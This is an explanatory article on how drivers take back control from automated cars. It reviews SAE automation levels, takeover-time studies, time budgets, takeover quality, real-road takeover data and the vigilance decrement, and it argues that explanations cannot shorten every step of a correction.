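# Taking back control from automated systems in real time, and why explainability is not enough

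## What does it mean to correct an automated system while it is running?

Correcting an automated system in real time means stopping, overriding or redirecting it while it is running. A driver might take the wheel back from a car that steers itself, a remote operator might tell a stalled driverless car how to get round an obstacle, and an office worker might halt a software agent halfway through a task. Engineers rely on these people to handle whatever the machine cannot. Most research on how well this works concerns cars.

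Suppose a car is travelling on a motorway at 120 km/h, or about 33 metres per second. It is steering itself and controlling its own speed while the driver reads a message. Roadworks close the lane 233 metres ahead, in a layout the system cannot handle. If nothing changes, the car will reach the barrier in seven seconds. The driver takes two of those seconds to finish the message, and the car travels 67 metres in that time.

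### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback

Whether the driver should have been reading depends on the kind of automation in the car. The usual scale comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels according to the roles of the person and the machine. The two roles that matter for a takeover are watching the road and acting as the fallback, which means dealing with the situation when the system can no longer drive.

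| SAE level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Nothing, or either steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver, throughout | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives within set limits | System | Fallback user, who must take over when asked |
| 4, driverless operation | Drives within set limits | System | System |
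| 5 | Drives without such limits | System | System |

At Level 2, the driver reading the message is already in breach. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the industry association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, requires that driver to be ready to take control "with or without warning". At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may read the message and is called a fallback user. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that follows the SAE text, requires this person to respond both to the system's requests and to evident failures in the vehicle (DDT stands for "dynamic driving task", the driving itself). The second duty is hard to reconcile with permission to look away, because a person absorbed in a film will feel a burst tyre but will not see the car misread a lane marking.

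Level 3 systems are rare. In *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025) counted three makers that had brought one to market by August 2025 (Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW). The Mercedes system sold in the United States worked only in conditions such as heavy highway traffic, at up to 40 mph. The motorway example is nonetheless within the rules in some countries, because the United Nations regulation that first limited such systems to 60 km/h now permits 130 km/h.

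The levels define the driver's role. Under the SAE standard, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has that role "even while s/he is neglecting it". Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, instead classified what people are actually doing. Their scheme includes a rating of the driver's monitoring, from 0 (asleep at the wheel) to 1 (fully aware of the road). Two people driving the same model of Level 2 car can therefore be in different driving states on the same stretch of motorway. This seems the better description for predicting a collision, because the outcome depends on where the driver's attention is and hardly at all on where it is supposed to be.

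### Three ways a correction begins

Lu and colleagues also classified transfers of control by who starts the transfer, who is in control after it, and whether it had to happen. In three of their six types, the human ends up driving.

In the most studied type of correction, the system detects that it is near its limits and issues a takeover request. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) describes a Level 3 car in congested freeway traffic that meets emergency responders sending everyone down an exit because of a crash. The car issues a request, and the person in the driver's seat continues manually. SAE's *Automated driving*, an early summary of the levels of automation, described such a request as a notice that the human should "promptly" begin or resume driving, though how quickly they need to respond depends on the road.

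In a silent failure, the system makes an error or meets something it cannot handle, but gives no warning or request to take over. The driver has to work out from the road or the car's behaviour that something is wrong. The time to take over is measured from the first visible sign of danger, whether or not anyone sees it.

The driver can also step in by choice when nothing is wrong, such as by switching off cruise control on a quiet road. Lu and colleagues rated this as less critical because both driver and machine are usually able to drive at that moment. But they noted that a driver may take over when the machine is more capable, for instance in a fast platoon of cars with short gaps, or after not watching the road for a while. Standardland's *Level 3 ADS*, a standards glossary entry on automated driving systems, lists similar reasons a Level 3 user may intervene: a request, a system failure,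 or "other reasons".

The 2016 scheme classifies only completed transitions, so it omits silent failures that the driver never notices. It also treats driver-initiated takeovers as comparatively well prepared because whoever starts the change is usually ready for it, which is a fair assumption for drivers who noticed the failure.

These distinctions are harder to draw while driving. A driver who looks up from a message and sees a barrier ahead, without having heard a takeover request, cannot tell whether the car has detected it. If they take the wheel, they may be catching a failure or intervening by choice, and they don't have time to find out which.

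### The chain and the clock

However the correction begins, it takes five steps. The person must notice that something needs attention, understand the situation, choose what to do, act, and then stabilise the car, which means finishing the manoeuvre and returning to steady driving. Psychologists call the first two steps situation awareness. Mica Endsley's standard definition of it is perceiving what is around, comprehending what it means, and projecting what it will do next.

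*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes how a driver takes over a Level 3 car. When the system reaches its operating limit, it issues a takeover request and may begin to slow the car. The driver leaves the other task, then perceives and understands the situation and predicts what will happen next. Attention lags because the two tasks compete for it. The driver then makes a first conscious input, which researchers generally define as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent of its travel. The takeover time is the interval from the request to that input. Some researchers end the interval earlier, when the driver is physically ready to take control, but a driver can have both hands on the wheel and not yet know what to do.

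A correction succeeds only if all of this fits into the time left:

*notice + understand + choose + act + stabilise + machine response < time budget*

The time budget runs from the takeover request, or from the first sign of danger if no request comes, to the collision or the system's limit. Machine response is the delay between the person's input and its effect. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's guide, a Level 2 system disengages "immediately upon driver request". The brakes and tyres still take a moment to respond to the driver's input.

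Suppose, using made-up figures, that the car in the example sounds a request seven seconds from the barrier. The driver takes 1 second to notice, 1.5 to understand, 0.5 to choose and 0.5 to act, so the takeover time is 3.5 seconds. The lane change takes another 2.5 seconds and the machine adds 0.2, for a total of 6.2 seconds. That leaves 0.8 seconds to spare, or about 27 metres. If the driver finishes the message first, the takeover time rises to 5.5 seconds. That is still under seven seconds, but the total is now 8.2, so the car would hit the barrier before completing the lane change.

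Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) name these intervals in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*. The takeover buffer is what remains of the budget after the takeover time. It divides into a safety buffer, the time needed to complete the evasive manoeuvre, and a comfort buffer, whatever is left after that. They trace the idea of comparing the time available with the time needed to work by Marberger and colleagues in 2017. A negative takeover buffer means that the time ran out before the driver did anything. A positive one does not guarantee safety, because the comfort buffer must not fall below zero either. The late driver above had a takeover buffer of 1.5 seconds and still crashed.

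The inequality assumes that people complete the steps one after another, but they can overlap them or take them out of order, such as by braking first and working out why afterwards. This hurried response, which Liang and colleagues call "rush control", saves time but lowers takeover quality, meaning how safely and steadily the person drives after the first input. The inequality also treats the time left as fixed, when it depends on the car's speed. At 60 km/h, the same 233 metres take fourteen seconds to cover, so a car that slows down while requesting a takeover gives its driver more time to respond.

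Which steps take the most time or effort depends on the kind of correction. A request to take over is meant to make noticing quick, and most of the effort then goes into understanding the situation. In a silent failure, noticing has no time limit and can use up all the time available for the correction. A driver who steps in by choice has usually completed the first three steps before time becomes short.

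### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Where a person starts in this chain depends on how closely they were following events beforehand. People usually describe this as being in or out of "the loop", a term probably borrowed from control engineering, where a controller senses the state of a system, acts on it and senses the result. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, found one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" in a 1972 American patent on automated aircraft control. They also found that the specialists in their own working group disagreed about what the loop was.

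Merat and colleagues define the driver's relation to the loop by physical control and monitoring. A driver in the loop is controlling the car and monitoring the situation. A driver on the loop is monitoring without controlling. A driver who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel of an ordinary car. To monitor, the driver has to watch the situation and understand how it will develop. Merat and colleagues regard the three states as regions of a continuum.

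By these definitions, a Level 2 driver should be on the loop, while a Level 3 fallback user is out of the loop by design and a takeover request requires them to get into the loop within seconds. Merat and colleagues left open whether people can do this safely without first being on the loop. Automation researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe a slower change. People who hand a task to a machine get less practice at it, and Lu and colleagues count the loss of skill among the out-of-the-loop problems, along with the loss of situation awareness.

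In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead classify human involvement in AI systems in general by what happens if the person does nothing. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can prevent, change or override the result. The same driver can have both roles in one car. A driver who must confirm each lane change is in the loop for lane changes, but is on the loop for the route if the car picks it unless told otherwise.

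The two vocabularies can contradict each other. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case but never reads one is in the loop for Baum and Laux, because nothing happens without the click. The driving definition, applied to an office, would put the same clerk out of the loop. Anyone who promises "a human in the loop" ought to say whether they mean the person's attention or the person's role in the process. A takeover requires the driver to be in the loop in both senses. On the motorway the car keeps going by default, so the driver is a switch, but can only act as one while paying attention. A Level 3 takeover request then makes the driver something close to a gate, because beyond the system's limit nobody is driving unless the fallback user takes over or the car can bring itself to a stop.

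### Correcting now and correcting later

Baum and Laux divide the on-the-loop role into three by timing. A synchronous overseer watches the system as it runs and can step in at once. An asynchronous overseer reads the daily logs or audits the system weekly, and can change only what it does next. An anticipatory overseer sets limits before the system acts and revises them based on how it behaves. This third role is useful for systems such as automatic emergency braking, which acts too fast for any human to correct. A person can instead adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand.

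Only the synchronous overseer can change a decision as the system makes it. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define oversight as monitoring and intervening to reduce risk, typically while the system is running. A talk in the same report lists reviewing an output after someone has contested it as a separate activity. Such review is useful when the correction can wait, as when a bank fixes a wrong credit score weeks later, but it cannot undo a collision. Some actions by software agents, such as renaming a file, can also be reversed later, while others, such as sending a message, cannot.

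### Where an explanation could help

An explanation is information about what a system is doing, why, or what it will do next. Explainability is how well a system can supply this information in a form its user can follow. Langer and colleagues report on a working group that classed explainability as part of preparing information for oversight, and listed monitoring and intervention as separate categories. This fits the five-step chain, in which an explanation can help with some steps but not others.

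An explanation could save the most time when the driver is trying to understand the situation. "Lane closed ahead" spares the driver a search for the reason behind the alarm. An explanation could also shorten choosing, if the driver learns from it that the car is about to brake or that the next lane is free. It might help with noticing, provided that the display shows the system's uncertainty before anything goes wrong. Lu and colleagues held that driver-initiated takeovers depend on clear information about what the automation can and cannot do. In a silent failure, however, the system is wrong but registers no uncertainty, so the display has none to show. Explanations cannot shorten acting and stabilising, because these depend on the driver's physical movements and the car's response.

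Reading or hearing an explanation also takes time. If it takes *r* seconds and shortens understanding and choosing by *s* seconds, it helps only when *s* is larger than *r*, and even then the remaining steps have to fit into the time left. An explanation that the driver read or heard before setting out, or a minute before the roadworks, uses none of the seven seconds. Someone auditing last week's logs has no such deadline and can read for as long as necessary.

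## How quickly and how well can a driver take back control?

The 3.5-second takeover time in the motorway example is made up, but it is close to what experimenters measure. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of 2.72 seconds. A car at 120 km/h covers 91 metres in that time. A driver who has just touched the brake still has to avoid the hazard. Researchers have measured the seconds after that first touch less consistently, and their findings are less encouraging.

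### Takeover times in 129 studies

Zhang and colleagues looked for experiments in which people with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals had to take over a car with Level 2 or higher automation. They counted braking, steering or pressing a button as a driver's first input. They left out experiments in which the hazard came into view before the alarm, because the driver could have been responding to either one.

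The studies had 4,556 participants and yielded 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition. The figure of 2.72 seconds is the average of those means, so a condition with 20 people counts as much as one with 100. The means range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the tasks were so different. In one experiment, people had to brake for a bright red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers had a one-minute countdown to take over and took about 20 seconds.

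To separate causes from coincidences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions from the same study that differed in only one respect, then averaged the differences across studies.

| Comparison within a study | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
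| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s (five studies or fewer) |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s (five studies or fewer) |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s (five studies or fewer) |

Holding a device delays a driver's takeover far more than looking at one does. Part of the reason is physical. In another experiment by Zhang's group, drivers took longer to move their arms from the other task to the controls than to notice and process the request.

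Tasks that occupied only the driver's ears or mind had no significant effect on takeover time. They could still be dangerous, because a preoccupied driver may brake just as soon as an attentive one and then do the wrong thing. Age had no consistent effect, even though some of the studies compared people around 20 with people around 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously and getting less absorbed in other tasks.

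### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, although they can react just as fast when a barrier is fifteen seconds away as when it is five. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that the psychologist Heikki Summala drew for braking in ordinary cars, between a driver's ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over.

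A takeover time therefore describes a driver in a particular situation, and engineers cannot treat it as a fixed quantity. Drivers who take four seconds when they have fifteen might have managed in two. If an alarm gives drivers five seconds and they respond within two, they may have skipped the mirror check, so their speed doesn't prove that five seconds is enough.

The effect of the time budget on takeover time varies a good deal between experiments. The 2026 version of Liang and colleagues' review of 100 articles lists one by Wu and colleagues in which drivers had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds. Their mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, so they stopped using the extra time once they had about 11 seconds. Huang and Pitts compared budgets of 4 and 7 seconds and found almost no difference (1.75 and 1.79 seconds).

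A newer analysis also suggests a smaller effect. Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis pooled 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 takeovers using meta-regression, which estimates the influence of several conditions at once across studies. They associated each additional second of time budget with a 1.8 per cent longer takeover time. On that estimate, raising the budget from five seconds to fifteen would lengthen a 2.5-second takeover by about half a second. The within-study average of 1.35 seconds is much larger, perhaps because it includes comparisons between urgent and leisurely takeovers, but in both analyses drivers took longer when they had more time.

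Studies differ on how traffic affects takeover time. Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeover times were about 11 per cent shorter with each step up in traffic volume, and suggested that busy roads keep drivers more alert. Zhang and colleagues found longer times when drivers had to take other road users into account. The two results may be compatible, because Zhang's group coded whether other vehicles affected the driver's choice of action, not how busy the road was. Traffic could keep a driver alert before the takeover request and still slow the decision after it.

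### Predicting a takeover time

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model to all 520 means, to estimate the effect of each condition while holding the others constant. It predicts the natural logarithm of the mean takeover time. With the terms for vibrating alerts and medium urgency left out, it reads:

*ln(takeover time) = 1.062 + 0.285 (Level 3 or above) − 0.213 (audible request) + 0.098 (visual task) − 0.466 (high urgency) + 0.231 (handheld device) + 0.182 (other road users to consider)*

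Each term is added only if its condition holds. High urgency generally means an immediate risk of collision, with eight seconds or less to go. The first five terms add up to 0.766 for a Level 3 driver who is reading from a fixed screen, with no other traffic to consider, when an audible, urgent request comes. The exponential of this sum gives a predicted mean of 2.15 seconds. The sum rises to 0.997 if the driver is holding the device, and to 1.179 if there is also other traffic.

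| Situation | Predicted mean takeover time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from a fixed screen | 2.15 s | 72 m |
| Reading from a handheld device | 2.71 s | 90 m |
| Handheld device and other traffic | 3.25 s | 108 m |

Because the model works on a logarithmic scale, the effects multiply. A handheld device makes any takeover about 26 per cent longer, and other traffic makes it 20 per cent longer. The device therefore adds 0.56 seconds in the urgent case above, but 0.89 seconds when urgency is low and the baseline is 3.43 seconds.

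In the motorway example, the driver is 233 metres from the barrier when the request sounds. If they are holding a phone and there are cars in the next lane, their first input is predicted to come 125 metres, or 3.75 seconds, before the barrier. The lane change and the machine's response need 2.7 seconds, so the driver would avoid the barrier with about a second to spare.

That margin is less comfortable than it looks, because takeover times vary widely between studies in ways that none of the coded conditions explain. Zhang and colleagues put this unexplained variance at 0.136 on the log scale, a standard deviation of about 0.37. A study one standard deviation above the average would report takeover times about 45 per cent longer under the same nominal conditions, a bigger difference than the one a handheld device makes. They suggest driving speed, the intensity of the alarm and the driver's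 state, such as fatigue, as possible causes. The model is good for comparing conditions, but its estimate of 3.25 seconds is too uncertain to use as a specification.

### The average driver is the wrong target

Engineers could not work out how much time to allow from the mean takeover time alone, even if they could predict it perfectly. If half of all drivers took over in two seconds and half in five, a system that allowed the mean of 3.5 seconds would give half of them too little time. Real takeover times are not split this sharply, but they are skewed, with many drivers near the average and a long tail of slow ones.

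Conditions that slow drivers down on average also tend to make their takeover times more variable, which lengthens the tail of slow responses. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the means and the standard deviations of takeover times. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, younger drivers with no other task had a mean takeover time of 2.58 seconds in light traffic (standard deviation 0.97) and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic (standard deviation 1.17).

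If these drivers all had the seven-second budget of the motorway example, they would have to make their first input within 4.3 seconds, because the lane change and the machine's response take 2.7 seconds. The average driver would manage that in both kinds of traffic. But if the times follow a log-normal curve, as human response times often do, about 6 per cent of drivers would be too late in light traffic and about 22 per cent in dense traffic, nearly four times as many, although the mean time is only a third longer.

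Takeover times vary much more when nothing is urgent. Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which 26 people driving a simulated motorway at 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over in normal traffic. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that drivers under no time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer, depending on how engaged they were in another task. They also cite the argument that designing for the average driver excludes a large part of the population.

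Published mean takeover times may leave out the slowest people, because a participant who never reacts has no takeover time to record. Zhang and colleagues note that this makes the means too low. They also point out that accidents may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, which experiments with twenty or thirty alert volunteers will almost never include. They therefore decline to draw conclusions from their analysis about crash risk or how long a safe time budget would be.

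### A fast takeover can be a bad one

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure takeover quality. Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators from the literature and sorted them into two groups. The first describes how hard the vehicle brakes or swerves, how far it strays within its lane and how close it comes to a collision. The second describes the driver, using questionnaires about workload and comfort, physiological signals such as heart rate, performance on another task, and behaviour such as steering movements.

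The choice of indicator matters because one manoeuvre can score well on one and badly on another. A common indicator is the minimum time to collision, which is the lowest value, during the manoeuvre, of the time left before the car would hit the obstacle if neither changed speed. Some researchers treat a long minimum as a sign of a good takeover. Others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and puts the car behind at risk. For example, a driver who makes an emergency stop in a live motorway lane may stay well clear of a barrier but still cause a crash.

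An early experiment on time budgets shows the difference between how quickly and how well drivers take back control. For *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put BMW employees in a moving-base simulator on a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The car drove itself while the participants did a demanding visual search task on a tablet, either handheld or mounted in the centre console. After about fourteen minutes, an alarm sounded as the vehicle in front swerved away to reveal an accident in the lane. Half of the participants were then five seconds from the accident, and the other half were seven seconds away. A separate group drove the same route manually, with no alarm.

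The drivers with less time took over faster, so the shorter warning was better judged by takeover time alone. Those who braked did so after an average of 2.06 seconds in the five-second group and 3.10 seconds in the seven-second group. The first deliberate steering input came after 2.27 and 3.65 seconds respectively.

The driving was worse, however. Three people in the five-second group came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. Skipping this check saved time, but the drivers had been looking at a tablet and could not have known without it whether the manoeuvre was safe. The middle lane was empty because Gold and colleagues had kept it clear.

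Gold and colleagues also calculated the highest combined acceleration after the request, to gauge how close the tyres came to losing grip. It averaged 6.81 m/s² (about 0.69 g) in the five-second group and 5.67 m/s² (about 0.58 g) in the seven-second group. People driving by hand reached 2.89 and 1.78 m/s² in the corresponding situations.

The difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 15 and 13 people left in the analysis. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that two extra seconds help than that having been out of the loop impairs drivers. That impairment persisted even when drivers had more time. After their first input, drivers in the seven-second automated group had about 4.1 seconds left to act. The manual drivers with the shorter warning had about 3.8 seconds, yet they swerved and braked half as hard.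 They had been watching the road all along and knew what was around them, and a couple of extra seconds could not make up for the automated group's lack of that knowledge.

Across studies, too, quicker takeovers tend to be rougher. According to NRSO, the road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens, Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and swerving, more variable lane position and moderately higher crash rates. Urgency could explain both the speed and the roughness, since a very close obstacle forces drivers to respond at once and manoeuvre violently, so the correlation doesn't show that responding quickly causes crashes. It does show that a short takeover time isn't proof that a handover went well.

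### How long the steering takes to settle

Within seven seconds, Gold's participants had either avoided the accident or failed to. Returning to ordinary, steady driving takes much longer. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) followed 37 experienced drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds for a full minute after the automation switched off. In one drive it switched off every six minutes, so the drivers could learn to expect it. In another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds or more.

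For the first ten seconds after the automation switched off, the car held its lane well and the drivers made few steering corrections. Merat and colleagues concluded that the drivers had hardly begun to control the car, which had already been travelling in the middle of its lane. Yet on most measures of quality, this would count as an excellent takeover. Between ten and fifteen seconds, the car's position in the lane became much more variable and the drivers made many more corrections. The steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, and a car at 120 km/h travels about 1.3 kilometres in that time.

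Not every takeover request needs to come 40 seconds before the hazard. The drivers in these drives did not have to act at once, and Gold's participants managed an evasive manoeuvre in a fraction of that time. However, the last step in the correction chain continues after the manoeuvre itself. In the motorway example, the 2.5 seconds for the lane change get the car past the barrier, but the driver then drives below their normal standard for another half a minute. A second hazard, such as a queue of cars beyond the roadworks, could appear in that half-minute, when the driver looks back in control but has not fully recovered.

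Merat and colleagues also concluded that drivers did better when they could expect the switch, though the evidence for this is mixed. After the predictable switches, drivers' gaze was steadier and they made more fine corrections, but the difference in lane position between the two drives was not significant. Because the unpredictable switches came just when drivers had been looking away, their wandering attention afterwards may reflect the distraction as much as the surprise.

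Part of readjusting to driving is relearning how far to turn the wheel. A car responds more sharply to steering at high speed than at low speed, and someone who handed over control in slow traffic may get it back at 120 km/h. In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and colleagues used a real car on a test track to test what happens when the steering has changed since the driver last held the wheel. According to Kubota (2016), writing for Stanford University's news service, 22 people drove a fifteen-second course with a lane change, and the car drove itself back to the start between runs. After four runs, the researchers changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1 for ten runs, then restored the normal ratio for six more. At 2:1, a given turn of the steering wheel moved the front wheels much further.

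All the drivers knew beforehand that the steering ratio would change, and they could try out the new steering on the straight. Their steering in the lane change still differed markedly from before, and they wobbled the wheel to correct for turning too much or too little. When the normal ratio came back, they turned the wheel too little and had to adjust again. Nobody missed the turn. The researchers explained that people can know exactly how the car has changed through explicit learning, but their movements adapt through implicit learning, which takes practice.

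This is unusually direct evidence about what an explanation can do. The drivers had a correct explanation early enough to plan around it, and they still did not make the right movements. The change in ratio was only a stand-in for a change in speed, so the size of the effect may be different in an ordinary handover. The kind of change also matters. In *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties*, a doctoral thesis based on several such experiments, Russell (2015) concluded that drivers adapt to the angle of the steering wheel and not to the force needed to turn it. A heavier wheel should therefore cause less trouble than a more sensitive one.

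### How much time is enough?

Later experiments commonly gave distracted drivers seven seconds to take back control. This is an odd choice for a safe minimum, since Gold's group found that drivers given seven seconds had poor awareness of the road and made very hard manoeuvres. Liang and colleagues cite further work suggesting that seven seconds may not be enough for most drivers in real takeovers.

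Their review lists eleven experiments and the time budget that each one supports, ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. The budgets differ partly because the experiments used different speeds, tasks and definitions of success. But readers should be wary of all the figures, because in eight of the eleven experiments the recommended budget was the longest that the researchers had tried, or longer still. Researchers who compared 4 seconds with 7 recommended 7, for example, and those who tested up to 15 recommended 15. Such experiments can show that one budget is better than another, but not when more time stops helping.

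Beyond some length, a longer time budget stops improving safety much, because the driver has already done everything the extra time would allow. Wan and Wu came closer to finding that point by testing six budgets between 3 and 60 seconds, and judged ten seconds acceptable. Very early requests may even do harm if drivers take them for false alarms and ignore them. But longer budgets can be more comfortable. Yin and Pan found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

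Liang and colleagues combine these findings into an inverted U, in which the outcome of a takeover improves steeply as the budget grows and then declines gently. They propose this curve based on their reading of the literature and describe the experiments needed to measure it. The rise has good support, but the decline depends on how much weight one gives to efficiency and drivers' patience compared with safety, so two people could accept the same data and place the peak differently.

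They also subtracted the takeover times in the listed experiments from the recommended budgets. The takeover times averaged 2.65 seconds, and the remainders, called takeover buffers, averaged 6 seconds. These averages suggest that drivers need two to three times as long after their first input as before it, but this ratio is a rough guide at best because the recommended budgets depend so much on which budgets the researchers tried. Li and colleagues tested buffers more directly by comparing 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset limit.

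By either figure, seven seconds looks tight in the motorway example. The driver with a phone in traffic has a predicted takeover time of 3.25 seconds, which leaves a buffer of 3.75 seconds, just under Li's minimum. A buffer of two to three times the takeover time would bring the budget to between 10 and 13 seconds. At 120 km/h, the car would then have to recognise the roadworks from 325 to 430 metres away, rather than the 233 metres in the example. Meeting the budget therefore depends as much on the car's sensors and maps as on its driver. The budget also changes with speed and with what the driver is doing, which is the argument for adapting it to each takeover.

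### What the experiments leave out

Almost all of these numbers come from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. A simulated crash hurts nobody, so participants may feel less need to hurry than they would on a road, and the measured times could be too long. It is somewhat reassuring that more elaborate simulators did not produce reliably different times from desktop ones, but even the best simulator carries no risk. Zhang and colleagues think that the direction of the effects is likely to hold on real roads even if the number of seconds does not. For example, a handheld device probably slows drivers on real roads too, but the delay may not be 0.56 seconds.

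Other features of the experiments make people look faster than they would be on the road. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through several conditions, and people take over about a second sooner the second time. A car at 120 km/h travels 33 metres in that second. The slower first response is the relevant one, because a driver whose car has run without trouble for months will have had no recent practice when the first serious takeover request comes.

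The volunteers also know that they are in an experiment about automated driving. Gold's participants practised with the takeover request before the test, and the researchers told them that the system was flawless and would ask for help when it needed it. Most car owners don't get this practice or such a clear promise. The participants were sober employees with an average age of 28, tested in the first 15 minutes of a drive. Few studies test tired drivers on long journeys or people who have been drinking.

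These biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows how far they cancel out, so there is no correction factor for converting 2.72 seconds in a simulator into a figure for the road.

Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, which Favarò and colleagues had collected from four manufacturers. This is less than half the average in Zhang's analysis, but the comparison can't show whether simulators exaggerate takeover times, because the drivers differ as well as the setting. People who test automated cars for a manufacturer are probably trained for the job and watching the road, which would make them fast in a simulator too.

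### Takeovers on real roads

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers in everyday driving, with no simulator or rehearsal. The recordings covered 364 drivers and 99 car models, all with Level 2 systems. They came from openpilot, an open-source driving system that can either control a car or log what the factory system does. Wang and Zhou removed takeovers in which the driver was simply turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light, which left 6,206.

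These recordings do not provide takeover times like those Zhang and colleagues pooled, because there is usually no takeover request to measure from. Wang and Zhou instead measured all times from the moment the system disengaged. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started before that moment, typically by less than a tenth of a second. So on the road, drivers often end the automation themselves by braking or steering, whereas in most experiments they are responding to an alarm.

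In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the conflicts were over within about two seconds, but roughly a quarter lasted more than five.

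One might read this as evidence that humans make things worse when they take over. The physics suggests a more innocent explanation for at least part of it. For a car closing in on the one ahead, Wang and Zhou give the relation

*change in time to collision per second = −1 + (gap × relative deceleration) / (closing speed)²*

where relative deceleration is how much harder the car behind is slowing than the one in front. Suppose the gap is 40 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, so that the time to collision is 4 seconds. It will go on falling unless the driver brakes harder than 2.5 m/s². Half of that would be enough to avoid the crash. A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² stops closing in after five seconds, with 15 metres to spare, but the time to collision still falls for the first 1.1 seconds. A margin that shrinks after the takeover is therefore compatible with a driver who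 is doing the right thing.

There is also a selection effect. Drivers step in when a situation is getting worse, so it would often have kept getting worse for a moment whoever was in control. Wang and Zhou say their data do not establish what would have happened if the system had stayed on. The data do show that the dangerous part of a takeover often comes after the driver's first input, and takeover time is measured only up to that input.

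Some of these takeovers were close calls. Among 749 cases that Wang and Zhou identified as safety-critical and reviewed by hand, 43 per cent involved a car rapidly closing in on the vehicle ahead. In 40 per cent of those cases, after the driver had taken over, the time to collision fell below two seconds. Drivers often braked hard, and in about one in six cases they braked harder than 5 m/s², which is in the range Gold's participants reached in the simulator.

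The recordings come from drivers who installed openpilot and shared their data. These drivers are unlikely to be typical motorists, and some contributed far more drives than others. All were also supposed to be watching the road. A Level 3 fallback user who looks up from a film has more to catch up on, and may well find the first seconds of a takeover harder than these drivers did.

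## Why do people who are watching an automated system miss its failures?

Wang and Zhou's recordings contain only takeovers, so they leave out drivers who never noticed a problem. Only the person watching can notice a silent failure, and people are often bad at this even when watching is their main job. Their attention fades when nothing happens, they stop checking a machine that keeps working, and they lose practice and situation awareness while the machine does the task.

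### Attention fades when nothing happens

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and to respond whenever it made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour than during it. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The task took no skill and the volunteers knew what to look for, so they probably missed the double steps because they could not keep up their attention.

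A Level 2 driver on a quiet motorway has a similar job, but the signal is much rarer and can take any form. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, cites two laboratory experiments on rare hazards. People could usually detect a sudden hazard from less than half a second of footage when half of the road scenes contained one, but they missed 57 per cent of hazards when only 1 per cent of scenes did. Real drivers can look for longer, but they meet an automation failure far less often than once in a hundred glances.

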